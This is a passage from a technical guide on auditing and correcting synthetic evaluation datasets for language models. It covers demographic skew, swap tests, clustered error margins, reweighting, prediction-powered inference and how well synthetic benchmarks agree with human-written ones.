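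| Age | Generated patients | After smoothing | Expected from the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 to 19 | 0 | 3 | 29 |
| 20 to 29 | 13 | 20 | 31 |
| 30 to 39 | 54 | 75 | 34 |
| 40 to 49 | 179 | 104 | 32 |
| 50 to 59 | 4 | 47 | 34 |
| 60 to 69 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| 70 and over | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Smoothing lowers the distance from the census from 0.67 to 0.50, but only in the table of counts. The smoothed column lists 47 patients in their fifties, while the dataset still contains four. Nobody has written the other 43 cases, so models can't be tested on them. Changing the ages in existing cases would not be enough, because a story about a 47-year-old's symptoms, job and family may make no sense for a 58-year-old.

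Wider bands have a similar effect. GPT-4-mini's distance from the census is 0.77 with five-year bands, 0.67 with ten-year bands, and 0.53 with only three bands (under 25, 25 to 59, and 60 or over). The distance falls each time although the patients stay the same, so developers should choose the bands before they see the data.

A census-style correction makes sense when the generator received a true value and rounded it. If a program set the age to 71 and the generator wrote "about 70", the program's log contains the original age, so the developer can correct the text or use the logged age in the audit.

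### An audit list

These checks use only the finished items and a target distribution. After extracting the values, the developer should examine:

- Final digits: count the last digits of ages, amounts and measurements as the generator wrote them, and calculate Myers' index for the ages. A result well above 4 for 1,000 people, or 8 for 250, suggests a default. Prices and other numbers that people legitimately round need a comparison with real examples instead of an even spread.
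- Names: count first names and surnames separately as well as together, and calculate the chance that two people share a first name. The same chance in an official register of names provides a benchmark.
- Category shares: calculate the total variation distance from the target for each attribute, and list the most common exact value within each band. For a random sample of *n* items, the distance expected by chance is roughly ½ Σ √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/(π*n*)), where *p* is each category's target share.
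- Pairs of attributes: start with pairs that have a known relationship, such as name and sex, age and date of birth, or disease and sex. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, so tests at the 5 percent level would raise about two false alarms even in a perfect dataset. Docking and colleagues and Krieger and colleagues both adjusted their tests to limit such false alarms.
- Empty groups: list every group that has a target share but no items, including records with missing information if real records have them. The chance that a random sample of *n* items would miss a group with share *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Among 250 patients, it is about 7 percent for Black Caribbean people, who make up 1.0 percent of the census population, but only 0.04 percent for Indian people, who make up 3.1 percent. An empty group needs new items, whatever the reason for its absence.

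## How skewed values change a score, and when reweighting repairs it

An audit measures how far a dataset is from its target distribution, but a large distance does not always mean a wrong score. If a model is equally accurate for patients of every age, a test full of 47-year-olds will give the same score as one with patients of all ages. The error depends on both the skew and how much the model's accuracy varies across values.

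### The error in an average score

Let *p*ᵢ be the share of value *i* in the dataset, *q*ᵢ its share in the target, and *a*ᵢ the tested model's accuracy on items with that value. The model's score on the dataset is Σ *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, and the score the developer wants is Σ *q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The difference is:

error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *a*ᵢ

The excess shares add up to the total variation distance, and the error is largest if the model is at its best on every overrepresented value and at its worst on every underrepresented one. This gives an upper limit:

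|error| ≤ total variation distance × (highest *a*ᵢ − lowest *a*ᵢ)

Suppose two models take a medical test in which every patient is between 25 and 59, as in both of the cohorts that Veenhuizen and O’Malley generated. The accuracies here are invented, but the age shares come from the census:

| | Patients aged 25 to 59 | All other patients | Score on the dataset | Score with census ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
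| Share in the census | 46.6% | 53.4% | | |
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 90% | 79.3% |
| Model B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The distance is 0.534 and model A's accuracy varies by 20 points, so its score can be wrong by at most 10.7 points, and with only two groups the error is exactly that large. Model A leads by 6 points on the dataset, but model B leads by 4.7 when the ages match the census. Model A would lead only if more than 70 percent of the patients were aged 25 to 59, as they might be at a clinic for factory workers.

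The same formula applies to the gap between two models' accuracies. If both models do equally badly on the missing patients, both scores are too high but the ranking is right. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) cites an example from drug research in which the rules for building a benchmark excluded some of the negative cases. Every model did worse on the excluded cases, but the two trained models kept their order.

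Close rankings are less secure. The same paper describes two reasoning benchmarks on which models descended from Llama and from Qwen were nearly tied. Selecting questions by two features that predicted which family would do better could produce a gap of 6 to 11 points in either direction. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sampled benchmark questions in several less targeted ways. A typical model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and some pairs of models switched order.

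Total variation distance can exaggerate the problem when values have a natural order, because it treats a move from age 40 to 41 like a move from 40 to 90. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far values move. It proves that this distance, measured on a scale of difficulty, limits the error in the gap between two models' scores. The same reasoning applies to ages. If a generator rounds realistic ages to the nearest five, the total variation distance over exact ages is about 0.8, but the average customer's age changes by only 1.2 years. If a model's accuracy changes by at most half a point per year of age, its score is off by at most 0.6 points.

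All these limits assume that the generated items in each group are as hard as the real cases. If *d*ᵢ is the accuracy on the dataset's items and *a*ᵢ the accuracy on real cases, the full error has two parts:

error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × *d*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ)

The first sum comes from the wrong mix of groups, and reweighting can remove it. The second comes from unrealistic items within the groups, and reweighting the groups will not reduce it. The second sum would be large, for example, if every generated patient over 60 had a textbook case of a common disease.

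### Swapping values to see whether they matter

If a model is equally accurate on every value, skew in the dataset causes no error in its score. A developer can check for equal accuracy by changing only one value in an item and comparing the model's answers.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, shows how to build such pairs. Its researchers changed each patient's sex and first name but kept the symptoms, vital signs, medical history and medicines. They left out conditions such as pregnancy, where the patient's sex should affect the answer. In a separate test, they changed only the name, using another from the same sex and racial group, such as Aaliyah for Keisha. If this alters the answers as often as changing both sex and name does, the model is probably reacting to any change of name rather than to the patient's sex.

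A swap test also needs a repeat of the original prompt, because models sometimes answer the same prompt differently. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) asked GPT-4o 50 questions twice, first with the original labels on the answer options and then with new ones. GPT-4o got 39 right each time but changed 11 answers. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. When the researchers repeated the original prompt, four answers changed.

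For an average score, only the balance of gains and losses matters. If a swap turns *g* wrong answers right and *l* right answers wrong among *n* items, the change in accuracy and its approximate standard error are:

change = (*g* − *l*)/*n*, standard error ≈ √(*g* + *l*)/*n*

With 10 gains and 30 losses in 500 items, accuracy falls by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so the value probably matters. If there were 20 gains and 20 losses, accuracy would not change, but the model would still treat some customers differently because of an irrelevant detail. A test of fairness or consistency should count those changes as failures.

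### What recent swap tests have found

Changing the names in school mathematics problems seems to have little effect on models' scores. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open-weight models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems that earlier researchers had made by changing the names and numbers in 100 questions. The earlier study had reported a general fall in accuracy. After accounting for the dependence among the 50 variants of each question, the retest found a significant change in only eight models. The new problems also contained larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The models were all fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

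That experiment changed names and numbers together, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) applied one kind of change at a time to problems from three benchmarks, keeping the correct answer the same. Across eight models, replacing a named person or thing turned fewer correct answers wrong than reordering paragraphs or rewriting the problem for a farmer or a chef. Even adding blank space turned 11.7 percent of correct answers wrong, so a developer should compare any swap with both a trivial edit and a rerun of the unchanged problem.

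Testing only one replacement value per problem can miss most of the problems where changing the value changes correctness. Thakur and colleagues made about 13 variations of each problem, and correctness changed at least once in 67 percent of problems. One variation would have revealed only 30 percent of those problems, and eight would have revealed 88 percent.

Names had a larger effect in a test of social understanding. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) asks models to interpret scenes in which characters are polite but hostile. When it renamed the characters in 508 questions, the base model and three larger models lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. The paper's own model, trained for the task, lost nothing. If the other models knew some of the original characters, part of their loss could come from no longer recognising them. Renaming an invented bank customer would not have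 this effect.

Tests with medical questions give the strongest reason for concern. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence describing the patient's sex and race to 150 medical exam questions, using six combinations. Across six models, 20.3 percent of the answers differed from the model's answer to the original question. That figure probably overstates the effect of sex and race. The added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever the question's opening didn't state one, even when the case concerned a newborn. They also compared each answer with a single baseline, so some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

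*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) used cleaner pairs, in which the patient's background differed but the clinical text was identical. Half of its 1,152 case descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, and ten models from 2023 to 2025 diagnosed anorexia in almost all of these, whatever the patient's background. In the ambiguous cases, however, the models diagnosed depression in 71 percent of Latine patients, 62 percent of Black patients and 25 percent of White patients.

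The researchers recorded which diagnosis each model gave, not whether it was correct, but the error formula works for any average. One default can distort one result from a dataset and leave another almost unchanged. Suppose a generator made every patient in the ambiguous cases White. The models would diagnose depression in 25 percent of cases, compared with about 44 percent in the balanced set. The anorexia rate would barely change, at 25 percent compared with 24 percent, because the models diagnosed anorexia much more often in Asian patients and less often in Black and Latine patients, and these differences nearly cancel out.

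A developer who tried the swap only on clear cases would have concluded that background was irrelevant. A swap test should use items as hard and ambiguous as those in the full dataset.

Swaps also change results outside medicine. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) filled the same sentences with the names of different politicians, countries and companies. Sixteen models judged the sentences more favourably when they named Sweden rather than Syria, and Google rather than Venezuela's state oil company. Most of the sentences were model-written, but two versions of a Llama model showed similar biases towards particular names on real text, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.98. Generated items can therefore be good enough for a swap test even if their frequencies are wrong.

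However, a swap shows only the effect of the stated value. Real 80-year-olds have different illnesses, medicines and living conditions from 47-year-olds, and changing the age in a prompt changes none of these. If the swap makes no difference, the developer can ignore a skew in the stated age but still needs realistic cases of older patients.

### Repeated values and the margin of error

A skewed mix makes a score wrong on average. Repetition also makes the score less precise than it would be with the same number of varied items. If 50 items describe nearly the same customer with the same complaint, a model that fails one will probably fail many of the others.

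Statisticians call such groups clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If *n* items form equal clusters of *m* items, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the effective sample size is:

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)]

For 1,000 items in 20 clusters with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 0.1 × 49, or 5.9. The dataset carries as much information as about 170 independent items. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent margin of error for a model that scores 80 percent:

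| Items | Clusters | Correlation | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 714 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 169 | 6.0 points |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 196 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 39 | 12.5 points |

Writing ten times as many items for the same 20 clusters barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/ρ, or 200 in this case. Adding new situations helps much more. The correction applies if the 20 clusters stand for a wider range of situations. If they covered every situation the assistant would be used in, the developer could treat them as fixed groups, and more items in each would make the score more precise.

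In practice, clusters vary in size and nobody knows the correlation in advance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which developers can calculate directly from the results. If *s* is the score on an item and *s̄* the average over all *n* items:

standard error = (1/*n*) × √[Σ over clusters (Σ within the cluster (*s* − *s̄*))²]

If errors within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel in the inner sum and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, but if they tend to have the same sign, they add up and the margin of error grows.

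Twenty clusters are too few for this calculation to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated tests with clustered questions. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

Clustering is especially serious in safety tests, where developers hope to see no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model would fail 1 percent of the time, 299 approximately independent prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly clearing it below 5 percent. A thousand prompts equivalent to only 170 independent ones would not meet that standard, even if every answer was safe.

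### How a skewed answer key rewards guessing

With the most skewed answer key that Zhao and colleagues found, a model that always answered C would score 54.6 percent instead of 25. The effect is smaller but still considerable for models that guess only when they do not know the answer. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and otherwise picks a letter that is correct with frequency *s*, its score is:

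score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *s*

Suppose three models each know 60 percent of the answers but have different habits when they guess:

| Habit when guessing | Even key | Key with 54.6% C and 4.5% A |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | 70% | 82% |
| Picks a letter at random | 70% | 70% |
| Always A | 70% | 62% |

The skewed key creates a 20-point gap between models with the same knowledge. The gap also follows from the error formula, with the position of the correct answer as the value. The model that guesses C is right on every question whose answer is C and on 60 percent of the others, so its score rises by (0.546 − 0.25) × 40 points, or about 12.

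Weights could correct this, but shuffling the answer options is better, because the test keeps its full precision.

### Giving underrepresented items more weight

Most values are harder to move than an answer option. A developer who has already paid for 1,000 items may prefer to keep them and count some more than others. In poststratification, every item in group *i* receives the weight:

*w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

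The weighted score is then Σ *q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, which is the score with the target's mix of groups. The example below uses the age groups of the invented banking test, with 1,000 items and invented accuracies:

| Customer's age | Items | Share of dataset | Target share | Weight | Accuracy | Contribution to weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 50 | 5% | 30% | 6.00 | 80% | 24 points |
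| 35 to 64 | 850 | 85% | 40% | 0.47 | 90% | 36 points |
| 65 and over | 100 | 10% | 30% | 3.00 | 70% | 21 points |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | | 87.5% | 81 points |

Reweighting lowers the score from 87.5 to 81 percent, but also makes it less precise, because 50 items now determine 30 percent of the result. The effective sample size for a weighted set is:

*n*ₑ = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

Here the sums run over all the items, which gives 1,000² / 2,888, or about 346. The margin of error grows from about 2 points to 4.4, which is worth accepting to remove an error of 6.5 points. If the model's accuracy had been the same at every age, the weights would have widened the margin without removing any error, so a developer should check whether accuracy varies with the value before using weights.

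Repetition makes the loss worse. As a rough guide, the two effects multiply. If the 1,000 items also came from 20 clusters with a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 59.

When weights are very large, a few items can decide the result. South Korea's standards for election polls, which Song and Hong use as a yardstick, allow weights between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region. All three weights in the banking example are outside that range. For the youngest group, writing another 250 items would be more useful than counting each of the existing 50 six times.

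Developers should also choose the groups and the target before they see any scores. In the medical example, a developer could make either model win by choosing a target with more or fewer middle-aged patients.

### Raking when only separate totals are available

Poststratification requires the target share of every combination of attributes. A developer often knows only the separate totals, such as how many customers are over 65 and how many are retired. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until both match.

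Suppose a bank knows that 70 percent of its customers are under 65 and 70 percent are working. In its test, both shares are 80 percent. The table shows the weighted number of items after each step. The last column is the true mix, which the bank does not know:

| Customer | Original items | After matching age | After matching work | Final result | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, working | 700 | 612.5 | 562.3 | 578.5 | 660 |
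| Under 65, retired | 100 | 87.5 | 110.5 | 121.5 | 40 |
| 65 or over, working | 100 | 150 | 137.7 | 121.5 | 40 |
| 65 or over, retired | 100 | 150 | 189.5 | 178.5 | 260 |

To match age, raking multiplies the first two rows by 700/800 and the last two by 300/200. This leaves too many working customers, so the next step scales them down and the retired customers up. That changes the age totals slightly, but repeating both steps a few times brings the age and employment totals to their targets.

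The raked dataset has exactly the right totals, but its distance from the real customers is still 0.16, the same as before raking. Raking preserves the strength of the link between age and work in the dataset, and here that link was much too weak. If the tested assistant has particular trouble with older retired customers, the raked score will still be wrong. A developer who knows the real share of customers in each combination of age and work should use poststratification instead, which would reduce the distance to zero.

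### One million personas and two reference populations

Song and Hong tried both methods on NVIDIA's million Korean personas, which they divided into 204 groups by sex, six age bands and 17 provinces. The language model did not generate these attributes, so the results show what reweighting can do for a dataset already close to its target.

How closely the personas matched the population depended on which official figures they were compared with. Against the April 2026 register of residents, the distance was 0.0181, meaning that no combination of groups was over- or underrepresented by more than 1.81 percentage points. Against the 2024 census of Korean nationals, it was 0.0056. The register includes citizens living abroad and the census does not. The date also mattered, because the registered population shifted by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, mostly through ageing, while the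 personas stayed the same.

| Reference population | Distance before adjustment | After raking | After poststratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' register, April 2026 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 | 0 |
| Residents' register, January 2025 | 0.0075 | 0.0068 | 0 |
| Census of Korean nationals, 2024 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 | 0 |

Raking helped most with the newest figures, where the personas had too few people over 70. It made little difference for the 2024 census, because the separate totals already matched. The adjustments barely reduced the effective sample size. For April 2026, it stayed at about 998,000, with poststratification weights from 0.87 to 1.24.

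If a model's accuracy varied by 20 points across the 204 groups, a distance of 0.0181 would change its score by at most 0.36 points, which is too small to matter for most tests. Song and Hong caution that such a limit holds only if the personas in each group would give the same average result as real people in that group, which they did not check. The weights also do not correct attributes they leave out, such as the occupations in which Bae found much larger errors.

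Dividing the personas more finely, by single years of age, also left 25 of the 2,754 groups empty. A developer who draws a small test from the dataset will have the same problem with far fewer groups. The smallest of the 204 groups had 246 personas in a million, so a random selection of 1,000 would miss it about 78 percent of the time.

### Why weights cannot fill an empty group

A weight multiplies the results of existing items. If a group has no items, its share of the dataset is zero, and the formula for the weight would require dividing by zero. The developer also has no evidence about the model's accuracy there, so the true score could lie anywhere between two extremes:

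Σ over groups with items (*q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ) ≤ true score ≤ Σ over groups with items (*q*ᵢ*a*ᵢ) + share of the empty groups

In the medical example, model A's 90 percent accuracy on patients aged 25 to 59 contributes 41.9 points to its score for the general population. The missing patients could add anything from 0 to 53.4 points, so the data alone only narrow that score to between 41.9 and 95.3 percent. Model B's range is 39.1 to 92.5 percent, so we can't tell from this dataset which model would score higher for the general population.

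Merging the empty groups with a neighbouring group makes the calculation possible, but it assumes that the model does equally well on both. Model A would then score 90 percent again. Fixing the problem requires new items, but not many. If the developer added 100 independent items about the missing patients, in realistic proportions, and model A got 70 right, those items would add only about 5 points to the margin of error.

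### Combining a small real sample with a large synthetic one

Reweighting cannot fix unrealistic items, and a developer may not know which attributes to weight. Real cases can help with both problems, but they are usually expensive to collect and grade. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small set of trusted results to correct a large set of predicted ones.

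Suppose a bank has 10,000 real customer messages and wants to know how often its assistant answers correctly. A language model grades all the answers, and people also grade a random 200 of them. If *f* is the automatic grade and *Y* the human one, the estimate is:

estimate = average of *f* over the large set + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the small set

Suppose the automatic grader passes 88 percent of the 10,000 answers. On the 200 that people also graded, the grader passes 87 percent and people pass 80 percent. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 88 + (80 − 87), or 81 percent.

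The correction works even if the automatic grader is poor, but the gain in precision depends on how often the grader agrees with people. If it wrongly passes 9 percent of the answers and wrongly fails 2 percent, the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the human grades alone. With the 10,000 automatic grades added, 200 human grades give about as precise an estimate as 300 would alone. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) cites a paper subtitled "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", a limit that applies when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades.

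In this example, the messages are real and only the grades are synthetic. If a generator also writes the 10,000 messages, the basic formula fails. Suppose the generated customers have simple problems, and the automatic grader passes 95 percent of the assistant's answers to them. The estimate becomes 95 + (80 − 87), or 88 percent, which is 7 points too high. The small sample corrects for the grader's mistakes but not for the unrealistic mix of messages.

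Using the generated messages without correction is no safer. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) tested estimates based only on synthetic data for several text datasets, including congressional bills, and found large biases.

One way to repair the method is to pair each real message in the small sample with a synthetic version. The bank takes a large random sample of real messages, has the generator write a new version of each, and automatically grades the assistant's answers to those versions. People also grade the assistant's answers to 200 of the real messages. The correction is now the average difference between the human grade on a real message and the automatic grade on its synthetic version, so it accounts for errors from both the grader and the generator. The method still needs many real messages, but only a few human grades.

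Both versions depend on some assumptions:

- The small sample is a random selection from the cases the test is meant to represent, or the developer knows each case's chance of selection and weights it accordingly.
- The large set comes from the same distribution as the items that the correction uses. In the version with twins, the generator has to treat both sets of messages in the same way.
- The developer has not tuned the automatic grader on the human grades that later serve to correct it.
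- The cases are independent, or the margin of error allows for clusters.
- The small sample is large enough for its average to be stable, which is doubtful for groups with only a handful of real cases.

If only two of a bank's 200 graded messages come from bereaved customers, the bank will learn almost nothing about how well the assistant treats those customers, however many synthetic messages it adds. For a group this small, the bank needs to collect and grade more real cases.

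## Comparing synthetic tests with human-written ones

Audits and weights only address attributes the developer has thought of, but generated items can also be easier or stranger than real ones in unexpected ways. To check for this, a developer can give the same models a synthetic test and a human-written test of the same ability and compare the results.

Most comparisons of synthetic and human-written tests cover all features of the synthetic test at once, including its wording, format, topics and values. A gap therefore shows that the two tests differ, but not that default values caused the difference.

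### Difficulty, gaps and order

Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 percent on a human-written test and 90, 92 and 94 percent on a synthetic one. The synthetic test is 22 points easier on average, and the gaps between models are a fifth as large, but the order is the same. The synthetic test could help a developer choose the best model, but it would badly underestimate how often that model fails. With gaps of only two points, a small synthetic test could also get the order wrong by chance.

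Rank correlation measures how well two tests agree on the order. Spearman's version compares each model's rank on one test with its rank on the other. If there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and *n* is the number of models. Kendall's version counts pairs of models instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

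Both are 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

A high rank correlation across a wide range of models can hide reversals among close ones. Suppose a synthetic test and a human-written one rank ten models, from very weak to very strong, and agree except that the synthetic test reverses the top three. Spearman's correlation is still 0.95 and Kendall's is 0.87. For the top three alone, both are −1, and a developer who used the synthetic test to choose among them would pick the worst. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Perlitz and colleagues, which found that agreement between benchmarks varied in practice with the number and choice of models, and with whether only the top ranks counted.

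*SHELF* is a set of 62,899 model-written documents for testing library cataloguing. Its developer ranked 24 embedding models by how well they sorted the documents by subject, then repeated the test on two human-written collections. The synthetic ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.870 with the ranking on passages from old books and 0.765 with the ranking on catalogue records. Without the three weakest models, the correlation for catalogue records fell to 0.655, with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.93. A simple classifier trained and tested within each collection also scored much higher on the synthetic documents (0.88) than on the books (0.51) or the catalogue records (0.56).

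The two human-written collections agreed with each other at 0.958, which gives a baseline for the synthetic one. The baseline is useful because tests of the same skill can disagree for many reasons. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), two cybersecurity benchmarks ranked the same ten models on scoring software vulnerabilities, and the Kendall correlation between the rankings was only 0.29. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and marking answers.

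### Valid questions that were easier to answer

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether models understand the implications of negated statements, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as counting or subtracting. Both include bundles of slightly edited items, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers every item in the bundle correctly.

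The generator received Wikipedia passages from the original tests and wrote new questions and edits. The researchers revised its prompts over several rounds, had it write eight questions per passage, and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. One of them judged 73 percent of the final CondaQA questions and 89 percent of the DROP questions to be valid under the original guidelines. Some edits were much less reliable, especially those that added a reasoning step to a question.

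Sixteen language-technology researchers compared generated and human-written items and often preferred the generated ones. For reworded CondaQA passages, they chose the generated version in 32 percent of cases and the human-written version in 19 percent, with the rest tied. Gill and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the generated items, which followed the guidelines more closely.

To compare difficulty, they kept only valid generated items for which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words:

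| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models, which are now old, scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. On DROP, their scores rose by 17 to 24 points, but their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings works out at −0.3.

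Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. The CondaQA results support this better than the DROP results do, although the samples were small. For example, Llama's score on complete CondaQA bundles fell from 51 percent on the original tests to 36 percent on the generated ones, and its rank fell from first to last. The published percentages are consistent with 43 original and 44 generated bundles, so the standard error of that 15-point difference is about 10.5 points.

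The generated questions may have been easier for several reasons. The human-written CondaQA questions tended to be much longer. The original DROP questions also had to be ones that an older model answered incorrectly, and Gill and colleagues did not require this of the generated ones. Default names and numbers are a less likely cause, because the Wikipedia passages supplied most of the details. The researchers did not compare the diversity or coverage of the two versions.

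Generated items are not always easier. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compared 13 models on natural and synthetic cases of conflicting information in company documents. The models recognised 36 percent of the natural conflicts and 32 percent of the synthetic ones, not a significant difference. Their answers were less faithful to the documents in the synthetic cases, with an average score of 0.68 compared with 0.83 in the natural ones. There were only 27 natural cases, so their difficulty is uncertain.

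Individual models can also depart from the general pattern. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models graded mathematical proofs slightly more accurately on synthetic items than on human-marked ones, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.89. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did much worse on the synthetic items, so they would have misled a developer considering that model.

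### Tests built from documents

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) found much closer agreement between synthetic and human-written tests when generators worked from documents. They took 100 passages from each of 12 existing question-answering datasets. A generator listed the topics in each passage and wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They then had 13 models answer the generated questions and the original human-written ones without seeing the passages.

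The results depended heavily on the generator. The table shows seven of the 14 sets of results. The last column gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores, rather than the ranks, follow a straight line:

| Generator | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open questions | Score correlation, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 | 0.823 |
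| Five models combined | 0.907 | 0.610 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.890 | 0.478 | 0.548 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.797 | 0.434 | 0.578 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.753 | 0.456 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.253 | 0.418 | 0.544 |

The rank correlations use each model's average over all 12 datasets, so disagreements on individual datasets could cancel out. The models also ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Majurski and Matuszek say their method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

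GPT-4.1 mini wrote such easy multiple-choice questions that every model scored close to 100 percent. Its questions were very long, and the researchers suspect that the extra detail helped models find the answers. A more capable model does not necessarily write better tests. On multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced the human ranking better than GPT-4.1 did. *BenchBench* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.37 between models' skill at answering questions and their skill at designing tests.

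Llama 4 Maverick may have had an advantage, because it also rewrote the human-written questions so they made sense without the passages and supplied most of their wrong answer options. However, the results hardly changed when two other models did the rewriting.

The method also worked fairly well with textbooks. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions in six subjects covered by MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the rank correlation with the original questions was 0.83. They checked 120 generated questions by hand and found nine with errors in the question or answer.

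These results are encouraging for synthetic tests, but they provide little evidence about default values. One generated question asks in what year the French navy defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The place and the date come from the passage, so the generator didn't have to fall back on its own default values. This is consistent with the case for choosing values outside the model, but the experiment included no questions written without documents, so it cannot show how much the documents helped.

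### Similar rankings for search settings, but not for models

A synthetic test can be reliable for one decision and unreliable for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested retrieval-augmented systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model to write an answer. For each of four collections, it compared 100 questions written by GPT-4o with 94 to 100 questions from humans. Two of the human sets came from people using a software company's own assistants.

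The researchers first kept the language model fixed and varied the search settings, such as the number of passages retrieved (one, five or ten). Synthetic and human questions mostly produced similar rankings of the four systems. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and 0.67 when they scored them by meaning.

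The value was only 0.08 for a measure of whether the search ranked useful passages first. The top passage usually contained enough information to answer the synthetic questions, but it often did not for most of the human-written sets. A developer using only the synthetic questions could wrongly conclude that retrieving one passage was enough.

The researchers then fixed the search settings and compared five language models. Agreement was much worse, and several correlations were low or negative. Each correlation is imprecise, because five models form only ten pairs and a single reversed pair lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. But agreement was poor across datasets and scoring methods.

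Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions was partly responsible. Real users often asked general or vague questions, while GPT-4o generated specific ones, such as which award an actor had won at a particular film festival. GPT-4o was also one of the five models tested, so self-bias could have affected the ranking. It again generated questions from documents, and the researchers did not test whether those questions kept returning to the same topics or details.

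Recent models are especially hard to rank with a cheap synthetic test. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents build inexpensive substitutes for two demanding benchmarks, one on fixing software and one on using a command line. Each agent had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and an automatic marking program, and could see seven models' results on the original benchmark. The researchers then tested each substitute on those seven models and three others.

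The ten substitutes put between 41 and 69 percent of model pairs in the right order, while chance would give about 50 percent. Their Spearman correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.59. Close scores do not guarantee a correct ranking. The substitute with the most accurate scores was off by only three points on average but ordered just 43 percent of pairs correctly. The substitutes were also much shorter than the originals, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from having a model write the tasks.

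### Safety questions that produced different answers

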